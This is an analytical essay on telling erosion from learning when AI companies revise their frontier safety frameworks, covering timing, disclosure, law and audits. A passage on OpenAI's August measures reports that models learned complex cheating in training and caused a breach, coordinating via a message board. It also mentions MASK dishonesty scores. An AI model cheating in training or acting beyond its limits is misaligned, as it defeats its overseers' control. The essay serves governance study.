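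Tightening rules after a serious public incident can be almost no evidence of whether a company learns or cares only about its reputation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that learns tightens its rules after 95 per cent of such incidents, and one that cares only about its reputation does so after 85 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1 to 1. If nobody outside knows about the incident, the first company might still tighten its rules 80 per cent of the time and the second only 20 per cent, which makes the ratio 4 to 1 and the tightening much stronger evidence that the company learns.

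The useful cases are therefore those in which a company tightened its rules before outsiders could have demanded it. In June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached the High threshold for biology, the company announced stronger safeguards and more testing without waiting for a disaster. It says it has also strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as High in that area. In both cases OpenAI was applying its framework as written, which is some evidence that the framework had an effect.

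The halt in September may be better evidence. It began on the day of the failure, when outsiders probably didn't know about it, and it stopped work on OpenAI's most valuable models for 11 days. OpenAI's staff may still have expected the story to come out, because the company had been under intense scrutiny since the July breach. The first response to that breach is weaker evidence. Any company would try to contain a break-in, and OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep this one secret, because the victim was another company.

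The public knows about all these cases because OpenAI chose to describe them, which weakens them as evidence. If there were other private failures after which OpenAI changed nothing, it had little reason to mention them. The assessors who started work inside OpenAI in November might be able to find out whether there were any, if the company lets them see incidents it did not publish.

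## What would let an outsider tell erosion from learning?

No single fact about a revision can show whether it reflects erosion or learning, but several are more useful than its direction. The most useful are when the company made the change and whether it had new evidence that could also have led it to tighten the rule. Outsiders can often work out the timing from public dates, but they can rarely tell what the company would have done with the opposite evidence, because companies seldom say in advance what would make them raise or lower a threshold.

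### Better clues than direction

A rule barely constrains a company until a model is about to trigger it, so the pressure to erode the rule is strongest just before then. A company that is learning should instead revise its rules when a study ends or a test proves faulty, which could happen at any time. Suppose an eroding company makes half of its loosenings in the last month before a model would trigger the old rule, while a learning company is equally likely to make them in any month of the year. The learning company then makes only one in twelve of its loosenings in that last month, so a loosening is six times as likely to fall in that month if the company is eroding its rules.

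The real ratio is probably lower, because companies test hardest just before a release and find the most faults in their tests then. If the learning company makes a quarter of its loosenings in the month before a release, the ratio falls to 2 to 1. Timing also does little to distinguish erosion from strategic adaptation, since a rival's progress matters most to a company that would otherwise have to stop.

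It also matters which results a company had seen when it revised a commitment. Companies normally learn from the results of older models. It is more suspicious if the company had seen the scores of a model awaiting release, because it could tell from them exactly which threshold would let the model through. A company does not need those scores to learn from a laboratory trial or to respond to a rival.

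An outside tester could withhold those scores until the company had confirmed its threshold, much as drug researchers stay blind to their results. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot whose arrangement could be used for this. AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, tested a small Google model on questions that Google could not see. The test ran in a sealed part of Google's cloud, and the two sides agreed in advance who would receive the result. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report. Even with this arrangement, a company's staff would have a fair idea of the score from watching the model in training. In the pilot, AVERI also could not inspect all of Google's code, and the set-up was verified partly by Google's own services.

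New evidence is the best sign of learning, if the opposite result would have led the company to tighten. Suppose Tarn gives its virus questions to biology undergraduates, finds that most of them score above 60, and raises its threshold. This is learning if Tarn would also have lowered the threshold had it found that professional virologists scored only 50. If Tarn would instead have kept the threshold and asked for more research, its rule could only have been loosened.

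Nobody can observe what Tarn would have done, but its response to similar evidence at other times is a guide. Anthropic, for example, treated ambiguous test results as a reason to apply stronger safeguards in 2025, then cited the ambiguity as one reason for loosening its policy in 2026. If a company could have made its argument for loosening a rule when it wrote the rule, the argument is not something it has learned since. Strategic adaptation rests on evidence about rivals or governments, so an outsider can check whether the company tightens again when they become more careful.

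A company that has learned that one safeguard works badly should usually replace it with another that does the same job. American nuclear regulators did this when they raised their temperature limit for reactor vessels but tightened the limit on risk. Stelling and colleagues want AI companies to set a similar limit, by stating the greatest probability and severity of harm they will accept. An outsider could then see whether a company had changed its capability threshold or its risk limit. A company that had found its capability threshold too strict would raise only the threshold, whereas raising the risk limit would mean accepting more danger. But all twelve companies assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining such a limit. Failure to replace a safeguard is weaker evidence of erosion if the company can show that the old one achieved nothing.

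Whether a company discloses a change is the weakest of these clues. Loosening a commitment silently counts against strategic adaptation, which is open by definition. Disclosure does less to separate erosion from learning, because people who have deceived themselves will willingly publish their reasons. Silence also doesn't necessarily mean a company is hiding something, since companies fail to identify about half of their tightenings, which they have no motive to hide.

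The clues overlap, so an outsider should not multiply their likelihood ratios. A company that loosens a rule a week before a release has almost certainly seen the model's scores, so counting both facts as independent evidence would exaggerate the case for erosion.

### Four revisions compared

| | OpenAI's rival clause (April 2025) | Google DeepMind's "2x" change (September 2025) | Anthropic's version 3.0 (February 2026) | OpenAI's measures (August 2026) |
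|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the old rule about to hold up a model? | Perhaps; models neared High in biology by June | Unknown | Nearly, for automated research; perhaps within two years for other thresholds | It already had |
| Had the authors seen the latest results? | Unknown | Unknown | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Was there new evidence that could have gone either way? | None cited | None cited | Some | Yes |
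| Did an equal safeguard replace what was lost? | No, but conditions limit the clause | No | No; reports replaced the pause | Nothing lost |
| Did the company disclose the change? | Yes | Only as "sharpened" | The main change, but not most details | Yes, but not yet in the framework |
| Likeliest explanation | Strategic adaptation | Unknown | Mostly strategic adaptation | Learning, under heavy scrutiny |

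OpenAI's stated reason for its clause concerned rivals, and it listed the clause in its change log, so strategic adaptation fits well. Less reassuringly, the clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival is careless but does not require it to strengthen them if rivals become more careful. The public also does not know what OpenAI's unreleased models could do in April 2025. If staff already expected one to reach the High level within weeks, the timing would look worse, because the old framework barred the release of any model that still scored High after safeguards.

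Google DeepMind's change is the hardest to judge because nobody outside the company knows whether it had measured how much AI was speeding up its own research before it removed the figure. The change would look like erosion if the company had measured a speed-up close to twofold, and like learning if it had tried to measure the speed-up and failed. In the second case, the company could settle the matter by publishing the attempt.

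The public record is fuller for Anthropic, and it contains evidence of both erosion and learning. Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated research two weeks after saying it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed that threshold. But some of its evidence was new, and it was frank about the main change. It is still unknown whether Anthropic would restore a promise to pause if governments began to hold every developer to the same rule.

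OpenAI's August measures were a tightening, but the company might not have taken them if nobody had been watching. OpenAI attributed them to the Hugging Face breach and the early findings about Astra. Both were new evidence, and Astra's tests could instead have found no problems.

Outsiders still cannot tell whether the measures dealt with the cause of the breach. According to MINT Research, OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating and reconstructed the models' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

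### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their framework at least once a year (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the term, so the company is the first to judge which changes count.

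The section sets no standard for the justification and does not stop a company from loosening its rules. It may even let a company release a model under a looser rule and explain the change a few weeks later, though a court could hold it to the old text until it publishes the new one.

The same section of California's code bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. That might cover a change log that described a loosening as a clarification. But the section exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban would therefore apply more readily to a company that lied than to one that had sincerely reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion.

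*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to give every framework update a version number, a date and a changelog that describes "how and why" the framework changed. They must also give the European Union's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

Signatories to the code must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate or they are not following it. The code's examples of such reasons are all bad news: a serious incident, a near miss or a safeguard that has stopped working, for instance. A company must therefore reconsider its rules promptly after bad news but can wait for the yearly assessment after good news. This should make tightening more common, whereas the American rule for existing nuclear plants makes it harder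 to impose new requirements.

Samwald and colleagues also require each framework to estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. If a company forecasts in January that this will happen in June, then loosens the rules for the higher level in May, the AI Office could see that the change came just before the forecast date. The public may not be able to, because the office has to protect commercial secrets.

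### A justification is not a list

Zhu argues that both laws require the wrong document. A justification explains why a framework changed, but people who want to hold a company to its promises first need to know which promises changed. A company can meet the European duty to describe "how" its framework changed with a line such as Microsoft's note that it was "adjusting" the schedule of its reviews.

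Writing more about a revision does not ensure that a company identifies its changes. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 but failed to identify 58 of the 86 changes. Itemised logs did only slightly better than prose, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each published six items about their 2026 revisions, but Microsoft identified 3 of its 21 changes and Google DeepMind 14 of its 27.

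A company's account of its policy changes can leave out an important one. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. In the matching passage of version 2.0, it instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards were ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account, although the policy still provided for pauses elsewhere.

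California's law requiring companies to justify changes does not seem to have led them to identify more of those changes. Companies failed to identify 60 per cent of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five since. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference.

Zhu therefore proposes that companies list every material change and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline would do this automatically, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0. Its redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 marks 15 passages. Six are minor edits, and the other nine contain the five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries did not identify two of those five.

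A redline shows every edit but doesn't mark which ones matter or whether they loosen or tighten a commitment, so a company could bury a loosening among dozens of punctuation fixes. A list of changes can make this clear, but the company may leave something out. Publishing both would take little work, since any word processor can produce a redline. Readers still wouldn't learn why the company made a change.

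### Watching from outside

Companies do not always keep their old texts available, so someone else has to save copies. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label, although only Meta's replacement changed any commitments. ConductAtlas, an automated monitor, compares versions of companies' web pages, including the page where OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. Programs like this can detect an edit quickly, but a person still has to decide whether it matters.

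The Midas Project, a nonprofit, does some of that work through its AI Policy Watchtower, which logs companies' edits whether or not they announced them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes what the group found when it also compared companies' conduct with their frameworks.

In August 2025, xAI published a 50 per cent limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity, without some safeguards that critics said its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

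The same month, Google released an update to the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had done additional ones but did not describe them. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

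In each case the company interpreted the text narrowly without changing it, so even a complete list of changes would have been empty. The Midas Project is a critic of these companies, and some of the companies' readings may be defensible. But no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release.

### Making rules harder to loosen

A company could state in advance what evidence would justify loosening a commitment. Tarn might promise to raise its threshold only if a trial shows that people using a model that scores 70 handle viruses no better than people using a search engine, and to lower the threshold if the model's users do much better. SB 53 already requires a framework to describe "any criteria that trigger updates", but it doesn't require a framework to have criteria of this kind.

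The evidence for this proposal comes from outside AI. In one experiment, people who chose their preferred research method before seeing the results no longer favoured whichever study agreed with them. But about a third of published studies depart from their registered primary outcome. A promise made in advance mainly lets critics compare the change with what was promised.

Outside reviewers could examine a loosening before it takes effect. Starting in January 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to commission yearly compliance audits and publish summaries. California's bill originally included independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them to reduce opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Such audits check whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework should have changed. An auditor who sees only the current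 version of the framework would treat every earlier loosening as part of the normal standard.

A reviewer of loosened commitments would need the old text, the evidence and the dates when staff saw each result. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants outsiders to have similar access to training runs, including records of how developers responded to each warning sign. A reviewer who depends on the company for money has a reason to be lenient. AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor.

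Whether review improves decisions is uncertain. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report in October found weaknesses that the public version did not reveal. Yet when medical journals gave peer reviewers the registry entries for the trials under review, the number of discrepancies did not measurably fall.

A delay might do more, because it changes the incentive to loosen. If a looser rule takes effect only after 90 days, the company cannot use it to release a model that is ready now. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security had to stop, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. A 90-day delay would have forced it to meet the stricter standard or hold the model until August.

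A delay would also give outsiders time to notice a change. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* describes the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment as "buried" under that week's news of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Companies seem unlikely to adopt a delay unprompted. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) notes that internet platforms often change their policies with minimal, last-minute or no direct notice.

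No AI company has tested a delay on loosening its safety commitments, so we can only guess at its effect. A company might skip the delay under pressure, as the International Accounting Standards Board skipped its usual public consultation in October 2008, when the pressure to loosen its rules was greatest. The delay should apply only to loosenings, or it would slow urgent tightenings. Companies would then have a reason to combine a loosening with a tightening, so mixed changes would have to wait too.

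### What such rules could cost

Companies might write weaker first versions if they expect to be stuck with them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's more detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has less legal force. This is the best available evidence of the problem, but it concerns fines for breaking promises rather than limits on revising them. The compliance framework promises a changelog, which California does not require.

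Minimum standards from an independent body would limit how weak a first version could be. Gallagher suggests copying American accounting, where companies do not write the rules their auditors apply. The board that sets those rules has also retreated under pressure, but it left a public record of who voted to retreat and why.

Companies could also change what they do without changing the text. The cases from xAI, OpenAI and Google show that this already happens even when a framework is easy to revise. Stricter rules on revision might make it more common, because a company that cannot edit an inconvenient sentence has more reason to reinterpret it, though these cases do not show that effect. Anyone who restricts loosening therefore also needs a way to check what companies do.

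The remaining drawback is that companies would keep rules they no longer believe in. This could do more harm than a needless delay, because a rule that staff consider unreasonable can distort the tests that trigger it. Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he does not think the company gave in to it. He had argued for the change for a year before version 3.0 appeared. A 90-day delay would have lengthened that period by a quarter, and a reviewer with a veto could have extended it indefinitely.
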